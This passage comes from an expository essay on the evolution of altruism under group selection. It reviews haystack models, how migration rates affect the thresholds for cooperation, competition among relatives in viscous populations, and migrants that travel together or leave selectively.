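Even in groups that form at random, altruism can survive if the groups stay together for more than one generation. Bergstrom reports a result by Dan Cohen and Ilan Eshel (1976), who generalised the haystack model to any number of founders and let growth depend on the proportion of altruists. When isolation is short, altruists win only if the part of the benefit that returns to the actor exceeds what the actor gives up. When isolation is long enough, a population of altruists and a population of selfish types are both stable. A selfish mutant that joins a group of altruists does well at first, but its descendants gradually turn the whole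 group selfish and end up fewer than the descendants of an altruist in a group that stayed altruist.

Long isolation helps altruists in that model partly because some groups remain pure. Cooper and Wallace (2001), in *Group Selection and the Evolution of Altruism*, removed pure groups by letting 1% of individuals change type at random in each generation. They started with populations that were half altruists and recorded when, if ever, the altruists' overall share was at or above its starting level. The share always fell at first, because selfish types gain inside every group immediately, while the more altruistic groups need time to outgrow the others. It recovered in some cases, but eventually fell to nearly zero as selfish types took over each group.

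Groups therefore have to mix within a certain window, which ran from the 5th to the 10th generation with four founders per group and a benefit-to-cost ratio of 3. Higher benefits widened the window, and more founders narrowed it. When Cooper and Wallace mixed these four-founder groups every eight generations, the altruists' share settled into a regular cycle between about 65% and 81%. Altruists persisted as long as the mixing continued, without any lasting pure groups. Because the simulations started with altruists as half the population, they do not show whether a few altruists could have reached that level.

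Taylor and Wilson's analysis is compatible with such a window because it assumes selection so weak that drift alone determines how the groups change. They calculated the relatedness of mice in a haystack founded by one mated female. In groups kept at 20 mice, it rose from 0.50 after one generation to 0.66 after ten and 0.96 after eighty, so altruism needed an ever smaller benefit as isolation lengthened. They note that their high values for long isolation apply only if costs and benefits are extremely small. Their mice also behave altruistically only in the last generation before dispersal, whereas Cooper and Wallace's altruists bear the cost in every generation and face strong selection. Over a long season, drift makes haystacks more uniform, but selection also has longer to remove altruists from the mixed ones.

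The benefit of drift also depends on groups staying small. If a haystack starts with six offspring and triples every generation, relatedness stays close to 0.56 however long isolation lasts, because most of the chance differences arise in the first few generations, while the group is still small.

### Was Maynard Smith's test fair?

In a 1997 Web of Stories interview, *The first idea of population regulation by group selection*, Maynard Smith recalled that his model showed group selection could be effective if groups were genetically uniform inside and different from each other. This required isolated haystacks, each founded by a single pregnant female. He concluded that Wynne-Edwards's idea was interesting but false, because the animal populations Wynne-Edwards described lacked this structure. *Pollock on Wynne-Edwards* defends the model, arguing that Maynard Smith seems to have chosen its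 conditions to favour group selection, which makes its high thresholds more damaging to Wynne-Edwards.

Critics mainly object to the takeover assumption. In a second essay for ProSocial World, Wilson points out that it makes selection within groups as strong as possible. His example uses ordinary costs and benefits and starts with one altruistic gene copy among the four founding copies. After ten generations, the altruistic gene's frequency in the haystack might have fallen from 25% to 8%, and the haystack might still be 40% more productive than a purely selfish one. Under Maynard Smith's assumption, both the gene's frequency and the extra output would be zero. The biologist Gregory Pollock (1989) similarly objected that if a single cheat ruins a group, group selection can work only if groups with cheats die out as fast as mutation produces them.

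In 1987, Wilson simulated a haystack model without the takeover assumption. Altruists spread when the benefit was moderate, and he reports that they could do so even when rare at first. Taylor and Wilson then derived approximate thresholds for such a model. If the mice disperse after one generation, relatedness is 0.5 and the benefit must be twice the cost. With two generations and five offspring in the first, relatedness is 0.55 and the benefit need only be 1.8 times the cost, close to the value at which altruists became common in the simulation. If half of the females mate inside the haystack before leaving, the threshold falls to 1.4. These thresholds do not depend on how common altruists are, whereas Maynard Smith's K rises from 3 to 11 as the altruists' share falls from 50% to 10%.

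Maynard Smith's result depends on an extreme case, as critics say, but the case is not arbitrary. Taylor and Wilson themselves explain that strong selection and drift over many generations would eliminate altruists from every mixed haystack, as he assumed. His thresholds apply when groups are isolated for a long time and altruism greatly reduces the altruist's own fitness, whereas theirs apply when selection is weak. The 1964 model therefore identifies conditions under which altruists fail, but it gives no general reason to reject group selection.

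The successful revision also partly supports Maynard Smith, because kin selection can explain its result when mice disperse after one generation. A haystack founded by one mated female then contains only full siblings, and the requirement that b/c exceed 2 is Hamilton's rule for siblings. Maynard Smith accepted that altruism could evolve this way, and his 1964 paper introduced the term "kin selection" in print to distinguish this process from group selection. Wilson counts the same process as group selection because family groups with more altruists produce more offspring. The two men disagreed about how fast selfish types take over a mixed group, but much of their dispute was about what to call selection among families.

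Groups whose founders are unrelated would be a clearer test. Powers and colleagues mention soil microbes that rainstorms occasionally mix, and desert leaf-cutting ants, in which several unrelated queens start a colony together. *The Foundress' Dilemma*, by Fewell and Haney, applies the haystack model's contrast between individual and group advantage to cooperation among queens of another ant, the harvester *Pogonomyrmex californicus*.

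Whether cooperators persist depends partly on whether selfish types ever eliminate them completely from mixed groups. Powers and colleagues compared two versions of a haystack model. In one, selfish types eventually exclude cooperators from every mixed group, and cooperators disappeared from the whole population when groups had more than ten founders. In the other, selfish individuals compete more strongly with each other than with cooperators, as two species do when their diets only partly overlap. A single isolated group then settles at about 17% cooperators. With repeated mixing, cooperators stayed above 17% at every group size they tested, up to 100 founders, though only slightly above it in large groups.

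Powers and colleagues attribute this to variance, because random founding can still produce groups that differ as long as both types survive. That explanation seems incomplete, because F_ST is 1/n however rare the cooperators are. As they become rare, the variance between groups and the variance within them shrink in the same proportion. It probably matters more that selection within groups stops working against cooperators once they have fallen to 17%, so even a slight advantage between groups can keep them above that level. These cooperators also gain from their own restraint, which makes them weak altruists in Wilson's sense, so the result does not show that self-sacrifice could survive in groups with a hundred unrelated founders.

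## How much migration can cooperation survive?

In the haystack model, all groups disperse at the same time, but the groups of most social animals grow, split and die out at different times, and individuals move between them throughout. Arne Traulsen and Martin Nowak modelled such a population in *Evolution of cooperation by multilevel selection* (2006) and derived a threshold for cooperation that takes migration into account.

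### Groups that grow and split

The model has M groups with at most n members each, so n corresponds to N in the island model. Members of a group interact in pairs. A cooperator gives up c so that its partner gains b, and a defector gives nothing. Individuals with higher payoffs reproduce more often, and their offspring join the parent's group. When a birth would take a group above n members, a random member usually dies. Occasionally the group splits in two instead, and a randomly chosen other group dies out to make room. Members of cooperative groups reproduce faster, so these groups split more often.

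Traulsen and Nowak asked what becomes of a single cooperator in a population of defectors. If the two types did equally well, the cooperator's descendants would eventually take over the whole population with a probability of 1/(nM), one divided by the number of individuals. Selection favours cooperation if the probability is higher than that, which requires

b/c > 1 + z + n/M

Here z is the average number of migrants that a group sends out during its lifetime.

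Without migration, z is 0 and the condition follows from two takeovers. Groups split so rarely that a mixed group becomes uniform long before it splits. The cooperator's descendants must therefore take over their own group first, and then cooperative groups must replace all the others. Inside the group, a cooperator earns c + b/(n − 1) less than a defector, because it pays the cost and has one cooperative partner fewer (it cannot help itself). If b and c are small compared with the baseline fitness of 1, the chance of taking over the group is about

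(1/n) × [1 − ((n − 1) × c + b)/2]

A group of cooperators splits more often than a group of defectors by a proportion b − c, so the chance that it goes on to take over the population is about

(1/M) × [1 + (M − 1) × (b − c)/2]

Multiplying the two probabilities and requiring the product to exceed 1/(nM) gives b/c > 1 + n/(M − 2), which is close to 1 + n/M when there are many groups. Large groups raise the threshold because selection has more time to remove cooperators before a group becomes uniform. Having many groups lowers it because cooperative groups have more competitors to replace, and selection favours them at each replacement.

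Migration gives one type a second way to take over a group. A migrant's descendants take over its new group with a probability of about 1/n, but the chance is slightly higher for a defector among cooperators than for a cooperator among defectors. Cooperative groups partly offset this difference by sending out more offspring, but a net loss of c per migrant remains, so each migrant a group sends out in its lifetime adds 1 to the threshold for b/c. For 100 groups of ten, b/c must exceed 1.1 if nobody migrates, 2.1 if each group sends out one migrant in its lifetime, and 6.1 if it sends out five.

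The condition resembles b/c > 1 + 2Nm, but Nm counts the migrants in one generation and z counts them over a group's whole lifetime. Drift alone takes roughly ten generations to make a group of ten uniform, and the model requires groups to split so rarely that they last much longer than that. If they last 100 generations, five migrants per lifetime means one every twenty generations, or a migration rate of 0.5%. At that rate, cooperation with a b/c of 5 would fail.

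The result also depends on weak selection, rare splitting and many groups. With ten groups of 100 and no migration, the approximate formula gives a threshold of 11, while the version with M − 2 gives 13.5. Groups that split while still mixed differ less from one another than the derivation assumes. Simulations can relax these assumptions, but their results depend on the settings used.

### Competition between groups alone

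Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues (2024), in *Super-additive cooperation*, simulated 40 groups of 24 individuals. In each generation, either 8 or 16 members of every group migrated, a rate of 33% or 67%. Individuals played a game in which one player could give part or all of an endowment to another, who could then give something back. The recipient got twice what the giver gave up, so b/c was 2.

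Groups that exchange this many members are very similar. For a trait under drift alone, the island model predicts an F_ST of 0.07 with 8 migrants and 0.05 with 16. To spread, an altruistic trait with additive effects would then need a benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) above about 14 with 8 migrants, or 21 with 16. In the simulated populations, 4–7% of the variation in strategies lay between groups, which is close to these F_ST values.

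In the version with competition between groups, the simulation paired groups at random or with a fixed neighbour. Paired groups sometimes fought, and the winner replaced the loser with a copy of itself. Cooperation inside groups evolved only when three conditions held together: eight members migrated rather than sixteen, the richer group won with the highest reliability that Efferson and colleagues tested, and migration came before the game rather than between the game and the fighting. When migration came after the game, members of cooperative groups took their gains to rival groups, and their old groups had fewer resources to fight with. Migration then weakened group selection by shifting resources to rivals as well as by making groups alike.

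Even a much lower migration rate can reduce what selection among groups achieves. In *The Effect of Conflicting Pressures on the Evolution of Division of Labor*, Goldsby, Knoester and colleagues (2014) used Avida, a software platform in which small computer programs copy themselves, mutate and compete for space. They set up 400 groups of up to 25 programs. A program could reproduce faster by performing one of five logic tasks, and some tasks increased its speed more than others. Selection within groups therefore favoured the task that increased speed the most. Selection among groups favoured variety, because random sets of five groups entered a tournament at regular intervals, and the group that performed the largest number of different tasks left a copy.

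| Offspring placed in another group | Average number of different tasks per group (of 5) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 4.51 |
| 5% | 2.99 |
| 10% | 2.46 |
| 20% | 2.05 |

Each figure is an average over 30 runs. The average number of tasks per group fell by about one and a half as migration rose from zero to 5%, and by less than one more as it rose from 5% to 20%. For comparison, making tournaments a tenth as frequent lowered the average only from 4.71 to 3.85. Selection among groups probably still had some effect at 20% migration, since groups averaged fewer than one task when tournament winners were chosen at random.

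This experiment is only indirect evidence about altruism, because it measured division of labour and a program always benefited from performing some task. Migration may also have done its damage by some means other than making groups alike. Programs often took on different tasks by using information inherited from their parents, and some groups depended on several lineages that reproduced at matching rates. A newcomer could upset these arrangements even if the groups remained different.

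### What repeated interaction adds

In a third of their scenarios, Efferson and colleagues left out competition between groups and let each pair of group members play 100 times. Repeated play favoured cooperation only when the simulation allowed a narrow range of strategies, even though it lets players reward generous partners and stop giving to selfish ones.

The successful cooperators were "escalators", who give a large amount at first and then return somewhat more than they receive, up to the maximum. Once nearly everyone escalates, everyone gives the maximum, so how strongly an individual would escalate after a small gift makes little difference, and this tendency drifts. Some of the resulting populations can be invaded by "ambiguous" strategies, which answer small gifts with larger ones and large gifts with smaller ones. Strategies that always return less than they receive then replace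 the ambiguous ones, and cooperation collapses. Increasing the number of plays from 100 to 1,000 made almost no difference, and reducing migration nearly to zero helped only a little.

When Efferson and colleagues combined repeated play with competition between groups, cooperation often became and stayed common, even in populations that started out entirely selfish. In some settings this happened even when 16 of a group's 24 members migrated every generation. Repeated play already makes cooperation profitable among cooperators, so competition between groups only has to stop the slow drift towards vulnerable strategies. Differences of 4–7% between groups were often enough to do that.

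The combined model predicts that people will give back more than they receive from members of their own group and less than they receive from outsiders. Efferson and colleagues found this pattern when members of two groups in the Western Highlands of Papua New Guinea, the Ngenika and the Perepka, played the same kind of game for money. Neither mechanism alone predicted it reliably. The experiment supports the combined model as an account of present behaviour, but people could also have learned to treat insiders and outsiders differently without that evolutionary history.

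*Evolution of conditional cooperation under multilevel selection* reaches a similar conclusion for games with more than two players. The simulations had 20 groups of 20, a migration rate of 15%, and strong selection within groups. Each member decided how much of an endowment to contribute to a fund that benefited the whole group. When members could use only unconditional strategies, contributions stayed near zero. When a contribution could depend on what the others gave, the average fell from 50% of the endowment to below 10% in about 20 generations, then climbed to about 80% and stayed there.

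About 90% of the population ended up with the same strategy. Individuals with this strategy contribute nothing if the others give half or less on average. Above that point, they steadily raise their contribution, giving everything when the others do. A group of 20 such individuals contributes everything. If a single free-rider replaces one of them, the others see an average contribution of 95% and lower their own to 89%. As the average falls, they cut their contributions to 70%, then 32%, then nothing. Cooperation has collapsed, but the free-rider earns no more than the other members, so selection within the group does not favor it.

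This strategy also makes groups differ more in behaviour than in membership. At least three quarters of the variation in contributions lay between groups, whereas the island model gives an F_ST of only 0.16 for a neutral trait at this group size and migration rate. Competition between groups may account for some of the gap, since winners repopulated the losers' sites. But a newcomer with the common strategy also adjusts to the group it joins, contributing fully in a cooperative group and nothing in a group with a free-rider. Even so, cooperation was lower and less stable at a migration rate of 25% than at 5%.

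### Altruism with ten migrants per generation

The clearest challenge to the idea that altruism needs low migration comes from a mathematical model. *Altruism can proliferate through group/kin selection despite high random gene flow* (Schonmann, Vicente and Caticha, 2012) analyses a population in which each new group descends from one old group, chosen with probability proportional to that group's average fitness. A fraction m of all individuals then moves to random groups.

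Each group plays a public goods game an average of T times during its life. In every round, a cooperator gives up c and the other members share a benefit b. Altruists cooperate in the first round and keep cooperating only while at least a fraction c/b of the group cooperated in the previous round. Below that fraction, a cooperator gives up more than it receives. Selfish individuals never cooperate. An altruist has lower fitness than its selfish neighbours whatever the group's make-up, and would do better if it were selfish too.

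If selection is weak and groups are large, rare altruists break even at the F_ST that solves

c/b − F_ST = (T − 1) × F_ST × (1 − c/b)^(1/F_ST)

With a single round, the right-hand side is zero and the condition reduces to the familiar b/c > 1/F_ST. More rounds let altruists persist at a lower F_ST, and so tolerate more migrants.

| Rounds (T) | F_ST needed if b/c = 3 | Migrants per generation | F_ST needed if b/c = 5 | Migrants per generation |
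|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33 | 1.0 | 0.20 | 2.0 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 2.3 | 0.10 | 4.5 |
| 100 | 0.11 | 4.2 | 0.06 | 7.9 |
| 1,000 | 0.07 | 6.4 | 0.04 | 11.9 |

In a group of 100, twelve migrants per generation is a migration rate of 12%, twelve times the rate with one migrant. Schonmann and colleagues note that F_ST values below 0.1 are common in nature, including among humans. They also note that animals that hunt or share food together may do so hundreds or thousands of times in their lives.

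These results depend on the assumption that altruists stop cooperating when too few others join in. In the last row, where b/c is 5, the break-even F_ST is 0.04, so the other members of a rare altruist's group are on average only 4% altruists. In the first round, altruists give up c and receive about 0.2c, a net loss of 0.8c. Most of them then stop and lose nothing more. But about one altruist in 200 lives in a group where at least a fifth of the members are altruists. These altruists gain an average of about 0.16c per round, or about 160c over the remaining 999 rounds. Averaged over all 200 altruists, that is 0.8c each, which makes up for the first-round loss.

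The calculation also depends on some groups having many altruists even though altruists are rare overall. Schonmann and colleagues proved that the number of an individual's close relatives in its group varies widely from group to group, even when groups are large and random migration is heavy. In some groups, by chance, one family has left many more descendants than the others. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson (1988) had earlier assumed that whether one group member is a relative doesn't depend on whether the others are. Under that assumption, the share of relatives in a large group would always be close to 4% and would practically never reach a fifth, so repetition would not help.

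Altruists in this model stop cooperating after a single failure. If they needed ten failures to stop, 1,000 repetitions would have the effect of only about 100 in the table. The model also contains just two types, and Efferson and colleagues found that repeated cooperation can collapse when more strategies are possible. But those collapses occurred in games between pairs, without competition between groups. Schonmann and colleagues combine repetition with competition between groups, as in the simulations where cooperation survived, and both studies find that an F_ST of roughly 0.04 to 0.07 can be enough. The strict limits on migration therefore seem to apply mainly to unconditional altruism. Random movement is also an unfavourable case. *Sensitivity-Driven Migration and the Evolution of Cooperation in Multi-Player Games* (2025) finds that migration away from defectors can lower the benefit-to-cost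 ratio that cooperation needs.

### Why staying put may not help

So far, less migration has always been better for cooperation. It makes neighbours more closely related, so more of an altruist's help goes to other altruists. But individuals who stay at home also compete with their relatives for food and space. Taylor (1992), in *Altruism in viscous populations*, showed that in a simple model the two effects cancel exactly. (A viscous population is one whose members move little.)

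In Taylor's model, the population lives on patches with room for n breeding females each. In the asexual version, an altruistic female has c fewer offspring and provides b extra offspring in total, shared equally among all females on the patch, including herself. Each offspring leaves for a distant patch with probability m. Those that stay compete with immigrants for the n breeding places in the next generation.

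To find out whether altruism spreads, Taylor counted every offspring that an altruistic act adds or removes and weighted each by its relatedness to the actor. Let r be the average relatedness between a female and the young born on her patch, her own included. The act adds b young with relatedness r and removes c of the actor's own. The remaining b − c extra young take places from others. An extra offspring stays to compete on the patch with probability 1 − m, and the competitor it displaces was born there with the same probability. The total effect is

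b × r − c − (1 − m)² × (b − c) × r

Relatedness itself depends on migration. Two young from the same patch have the same mother with probability 1/n. Otherwise they are related only if both mothers were born there, so

r = 1/n + [(n − 1)/n] × (1 − m)² × r

This is the balance between drift and migration in the island model, and r has the same value as F_ST there. Altruism spreads if the total effect is positive, which means

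b × r × [1 − (1 − m)²] > c × [1 − (1 − m)² × r]

By the equation for r, the bracket on the right equals n × r × [1 − (1 − m)²]. Relatedness and migration then drop out of both sides, and what is left is

b/n > c

For cooperation to survive, the actor must gain from its own act, just as in groups that form at random. This condition applies at every migration rate above zero.

In patches of ten with b at 5 and c at 1, a migration rate of 10% gives an r of 0.37. Helping relatives is then worth 5 × 0.37 = 1.85, which exceeds c by 0.85, but the loss from displacing relatives is 1.20, so altruism declines. At a migration rate of 1%, r rises to 0.85 and the net value of helping to 3.24, but the loss from displacing relatives rises to 3.32, so altruism still declines. The condition b/c > 1/F_ST wrongly predicts that altruism would spread in both cases, because every patch has only ten breeding places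 and a successful patch can gain only through the young that leave.

Taylor found the same condition for organisms that reproduce sexually, and again the rate of dispersal did not affect whether altruism spread. His model was a response to simulations by David Sloan Wilson, Gregory Pollock and Lee Dugatkin (1992), in which females lived on a grid and helped their neighbours.

The timing of the help does make a difference. Suppose each of the ten females on a patch has five young, and the young help one another just before they disperse. The total benefit must still exceed ten times the cost, but 50 individuals now share it, so the help can be truly altruistic, with an actor getting back as little as a fifth of what it gives up. Taylor concludes that altruism is most favoured just before dispersal, because the relatives who receive help soon scatter and no longer compete with one another.

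In Taylor's model, individuals compete for a fixed number of places at home, so cooperation does better when its benefits leave. Efferson and colleagues found the opposite for fights between groups. Cooperation did better when its benefits stayed, because migration after the game removed the resources that a group needed to win. The best time for migration therefore depends on the kind of competition.

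The exact cancellation also depends on an assumption that few populations satisfy. Whitlock and Van Dyken (2011), in *Altruism in viscous populations revisited*, show that relatedness depends on a group's effective size, while the number of individuals sharing the benefit depends on its headcount. In Taylor's model, all females have the same reproductive prospects, so the two numbers are equal. When the effective size is smaller, as it usually is in nature, group members are more closely related than the headcount suggests. True altruism can then evolve, and low dispersal makes it more likely. Competition among relatives still removes some of the benefit of staying together, but rarely all of it.

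### Competition between neighbouring groups

A similar problem can arise between groups. If a successful group founds new groups next to itself, its neighbours will tend to be cooperative too, and it will gain little by competing with them. Akdeniz and van Veelen (2020), in *The cancellation effect at the group level*, studied this with groups arranged in a circle. In their model, defectors reproduce faster than cooperators inside a group, and groups with more cooperators copy themselves more often. Individuals migrate by swapping places with someone in a neighbouring group.

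Akdeniz and van Veelen compared two versions. Under global competition, the copy of a group can replace any group on the circle. Under local competition, it almost always replaces one of the two neighbours. Let r₀ be the relatedness between members of the same group and r₁ the relatedness between members of neighbouring groups, both measured against the population average. If the average individual is as likely to die through the replacement of its group as through a birth inside it, the conditions for a large number of groups are approximately

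global competition: b/c > (1 − r₀)/r₀

local competition: b/c > (1 − r₀)/(r₀ − r₁)

The global threshold is 1/r₀ − 1 rather than 1/r₀ because in this model the cost to cooperators does not reduce their group's output. If r₀ were 0.5 and r₁ were 0.4 in both versions, b/c would have to exceed 1 under global competition and 5 under local competition. r₀ tends to be somewhat higher when competition is local, which helps cooperators, but not enough to bring the local threshold down to the global one. Akdeniz and van Veelen proved that under weak selection the local threshold is always higher when there are more than three groups.

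Higher migration raises both thresholds, so cooperation still does best with little movement. But the gap between the thresholds disappears when migration is close to its maximum, because neighbouring groups are then no more alike than distant ones. It also disappears when migration is close to zero, because nearly every group is then uniform. Replacing one cooperative group with another changes nothing, so replacement matters only at the borders between cooperative and selfish groups, where a cooperative group has its full advantage. Traulsen and Nowak's assumption that groups rarely split also removes the gap, because it gives groups time to become uniform. Their threshold would therefore not show how much local competition hinders cooperation in populations whose groups remain mixed.

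Efferson and colleagues simulated groups that either moved around freely or stayed in place. When groups stayed in place, winners later faced groups descended from their own. Staying in place often reduced cooperation, but cooperation could still survive when repeated play was combined with group competition.

Cooperative neighbours are less of a handicap to a cooperative group if groups also help each other. In *Evolution of cooperation in spatially structured group-selection models* (2026), individuals play a cooperation game within their group, and groups play one with other groups. Selection opposes cooperation at both levels unless the population is spatially structured and payoffs influence which of several neighbouring groups dies out or fills an empty place. Cooperation can then persist because cooperative groups benefit from having one another as neighbours, whereas neighbours on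 Akdeniz and van Veelen's circle are only competitors.

Most field studies measure F_ST within a region and use it to infer how large a benefit altruism would need. This inference assumes that every group competes equally with every other, which Akdeniz and van Veelen consider unrealistic for people. Among the Shilluk, whose settlements form a line along the west bank of the Nile, feuds usually break out between direct neighbours, and the Enga of Papua New Guinea fight wars within their own ethnic group. For such populations, a high F_ST overstates how favourable conditions are for altruism unless neighbouring groups are also known to differ.

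## Does it matter who moves, and where?

Migration makes groups alike in the island model because every group's newcomers have the same make-up as the whole population. Other kinds of movement can preserve or increase the differences between groups. In the earlier example, two groups of 100 have 80 and 20 altruists. If they exchange ten members each, a migration rate of 10%, the effect depends on who moves. If the movers are chosen at random, the groups end up with 74 and 26 altruists on average, and F_ST falls from 0.36 to 0.23. If the ten who leave the first group are all selfish and the ten who leave the second are all altruists, the groups end up with 90 and 10 altruists, and F_ST rises to 0.64.

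To see what newcomers do in general, let q be the share of altruists among those who join a group. If the members who leave are a random sample of the group, its distance from the population average becomes

p′ − P = (1 − m) × (p − P) + m × (q − P)

The island model sets q equal to P, so the last term disappears. Differences shrink more slowly if altruistic groups attract altruists, and new differences arise if q varies by chance from group to group. It also matters who leaves. *Evolution with Stochastic Fitness and Stochastic Migration* shows that any association between a trait and the tendency to emigrate behaves like selection on that trait within the group. Emigration unrelated to the trait can only dilute selection when immigrants take the places of those who left.

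### Successful groups that send out more migrants

Sewall Wright expected the most successful groups to send out the most emigrants and so spread their genes through the species. This selective emigration was the last phase of his "shifting balance" theory. In the earlier phases, drift makes small groups differ, and selection within groups then makes some better adapted than others. Movement between groups hinders the first phase but helps the last, and in 1932 Wright wrote that "a certain amount of crossbreeding is favorable, but not too much".

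Rogers examined whether a moderate amount of movement really is best. In his model, altruists help their group only by making it send out a proportion g more emigrants, and at low migration g/c must exceed 2N. With the exact ratio of between-group to within-group variance in the one-copy island model, 1/[(N − 1) × m × (2 − m)], the condition for any migration rate becomes

g/c > (N − 1) × (2 − m)

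In groups of 100, g must be about 197 times the cost at a migration rate of 1%, 178 times at 20% and 119 times at 80%. Selective emigration therefore works a little better as more individuals move, and no intermediate rate is best. Group size has a much larger effect than migration. In groups of ten, g needs to be only 9 to 18 times the cost.

Rogers's simulations suggest that strong selection removes most of the advantage that groups arranged in a circle have under drift, which makes them differ more than groups in the island model. With 16 groups of ten and a migration rate of 20%, the ratio of between-group to within-group variance under drift alone was almost three times as high on the circle as in the island model. When altruism reduced an altruist's fitness by 0.1 and all-altruist groups sent out three times as many emigrants as selfish ones, the ratio was only slightly higher on the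 circle than in the island model.

Selective emigration can also let altruists and selfish types coexist. All emigrants compete for the same limited places, so an altruistic group gains less as other groups become altruistic too. The benefit per altruist is m × g/(1 + g × P), which falls as P rises. In groups of ten with m = 0.2, c = 0.05 and g = 2, altruists would stop increasing at about 73% of the population.

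A moderate migration rate can be best for spreading cooperation if cooperation has to be fairly common in a group before it can grow there. Schweitzer and Behera (2012), in *Optimal migration promotes the outbreak of cooperation in heterogeneous populations*, modelled islands whose inhabitants play a prisoner's dilemma repeatedly. They put just enough cooperators on one island for cooperation to grow, filled the others with defectors, and moved a fixed fraction of every island's population each generation, regardless of strategy. Cooperation took over all the islands only within a narrow band of migration rates. Below the band, probably too few cooperators reach any other island for cooperation to start there, and above it the first island loses cooperators faster than they multiply. Rogers's model has additive effects and no such threshold. Wright's preference for moderate migration may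 still be right for the cases he had in mind, which were combinations of genes that work well only together. Rogers himself thought that his model understated the importance of selective emigration because its effects were additive.

Migration out of productive groups also changes how much groups differ at genes that don't affect fitness. In *Phase III of Wright's Shifting Balance Process and the variance among demes*, Wade (2013) compared two patterns of migration in experimental populations. In one, migrants moved as in the island model. In the other, they moved from high-fitness groups to low-fitness groups. The mean migration rate was the same in both, but the rate varied more from group to group in the second, which led to a higher F_ST for a neutral marker gene.

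Unequal migration raises the average F_ST because the groups that receive few migrants drift apart by more than the others converge. This happened in the earlier example, where half of the groups received ten migrants and the other half received almost none.

The marker had no effect on fitness, so Wade's result applies to traits that do not affect a group's productivity. If altruism makes groups productive, their migrants carry it into less productive groups, and groups may become more alike in altruism while they diverge in other traits. Wade also chose the migration pattern himself, so his experiment cannot show that productive groups in nature send out more migrants. Ingvarsson (2000), in *Differential Migration from High Fitness Demes in the Shining Fungus Beetle*, found this pattern in three years of field data. The data do not show why some groups had higher fitness. If the only reason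 was a good location, their migrants would have no special genes to spread.

### Migrants that travel together

An altruist that enters a selfish group alone is unlikely to leave lasting descendants there. In *Modes of migration and multilevel selection in evolutionary multiplayer games*, Pichugin, Gokhale and colleagues (2015) compared lone migrants with migrants that travel in pairs or follow one another to the same group. Their model has M groups of n members. Groups never split or die out, so a type can spread only if its migrants take over other groups. Migration is so rare that every group is all one type again before the next migrants arrive. Pichugin and colleagues count cooperation as favoured if a single cooperator is more likely to take over a population of defectors than a single defector is to take over a population of cooperators.

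Suppose each cooperator pays c and adds b, which its whole group shares equally. For lone migrants, their condition then becomes

b/c > 1 + (n − 1) × M/(M − 1)

With 100 groups of ten, b/c must exceed 10.1, so a cooperator must get back more than it gives up. As in Traulsen and Nowak's model, cooperative groups send out more migrants, but not enough to offset each migrant's lower chance of taking over a new group.

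This handicap disappears if migrants keep following one another to the same group, as ants follow a scent trail. If the caravan is long enough, one of the migrants eventually takes over the group, whichever type they are. Cooperators are then at a disadvantage only while they establish themselves in their first group, and the condition is

b/c > 1 + (n − 1)/(M − 1)

For the same 100 groups of ten, the threshold is 1.1, so even severe self-sacrifice can spread. A long caravan in effect replaces one group with a copy of another, so Pichugin and colleagues get the same result as Traulsen and Nowak did for groups that split.

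Pairs also do better than lone cooperators, because two cooperators in a group of defectors are less likely to die out. Pichugin and colleagues also considered cooperative groups that encourage their members to leave. If cooperators emigrate twice as often as defectors and cooperating lowers an individual's fitness by about 10%, the threshold in their formula for 100 groups of ten falls from 10.1 to about 3.2. All these figures assume very rare migration. At ordinary rates, newcomers would often enter groups that are still mixed, and the calculation would no longer apply.

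Travelling with relatives makes a difference at higher migration rates too. Siblings carry similar genes, so a party of siblings differs more from the population average, in one direction or the other, than the same number of unrelated newcomers would. In the equation at the start of this section, q varies more by chance. According to Rogers (1987), in *A Model of Kin-Structured Migration*, travelling with kin multiplies the ratio of between-group to within-group variance by

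1 + 2m_e × (y − 1) × k

Here y is the number of relatives who travel together, k is the genetic correlation between them, and m_e is the effective migration rate, which equals m − m²/2 in the island model. If everyone moves in parties of three full siblings, the ratio doubles. If 2m_e is 0.1, the same parties raise the ratio by only 10%. Kin travel therefore matters most where migration is heaviest, which is also where groups would otherwise be most alike. Large parties have a disproportionate effect. If 90% of parties have two members and 10% have fifteen, the average is 3.3, but the effect is the same as if every party had 7.9 members.

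Rogers applied the formula to field data on several species. Male lions leave the pride they were born in, and in 43 of 47 successful moves to a new pride, two or more moved together. The formula gives a ratio about 1.4 times as high as if the males had moved independently. Among pine voles, 29 of 32 recorded moves involved a single animal, and at the observed migration rate, moving together raises the ratio by less than 2%. In people as mobile as the !Kung, the ratio would triple if whole sets of siblings, four on average, always moved together. These figures may be too high, because the formula assumes that each pair of groups exchanges many families.

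If F_ST would otherwise be 0.05, tripling the ratio lowers the b/c threshold for additive altruism from 20 to about 7.3. How often people move this way is uncertain. When Rogers returned to the question in 1990, he knew of an estimate for only one human population, and it was close to zero. Family ties can also increase differences when a group splits, since relatives tend to stay together. Ordinary migration then wears the new differences away. In five of ten human populations with suitable data, it would halve them in two to four generations, so splits have a lasting effect only if they are frequent.

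### Leaving a group because of its members

Individuals can also stay or leave depending on how their companions behave. Genki Ichinose and Takaya Arita simulated individuals who leave a group when they do badly in it. Cooperators surrounded by defectors have the lowest payoffs, so they leave most often. This rule can separate cooperators from defectors even if no one can recognise a cooperator.

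Takano, Wada and Fukuda (2015), in *Environmentally Driven Migration in a Social Network Game*, looked for the same pattern in data from the last three days of a 2013 contest in Girl Friend BETA, an online game. The 35,071 players belonged to 6,234 groups of up to 50 members and could leave their group at any time. Takano and colleagues counted players as cooperators if they fought shared enemies at a loss to themselves. About 22% of the players changed groups. In a random sample of 2,500 groups, 817 had no cooperators, while the rest had both types and earned more points per member. In the mixed groups, cooperators left more often than non-cooperators.

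These data fit the idea that dissatisfied cooperators leave to find more cooperative companions, but they don't establish it. The comparison shows who left but not where they went, and sorting depends on both. Groups without cooperators could also have arisen because players copied their companions. Cooperators in mixed groups earned more than the non-cooperators around them. Takano and colleagues suggest that players may have favoured partners who helped them, in which case cooperation was not altruistic in the sense used here.

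Cooperation can also gain when individuals leave cooperative groups, but for a different reason. In Taylor's model of patches with limited room, the benefit of helping relatives disappears because the extra young compete with one another. In a recent preprint, *The coevolution of cooperation and socially-mediated dispersal*, Prigent and Mullon let dispersal depend on the number of cooperators in an individual's birth group, and let both this response and the tendency to cooperate evolve. A rare cooperator in a selfish population can spread despite a net loss to itself only if young from a group with one cooperator leave more readily than young from a group with none. The extra young that cooperation produces then compete mostly with strangers.

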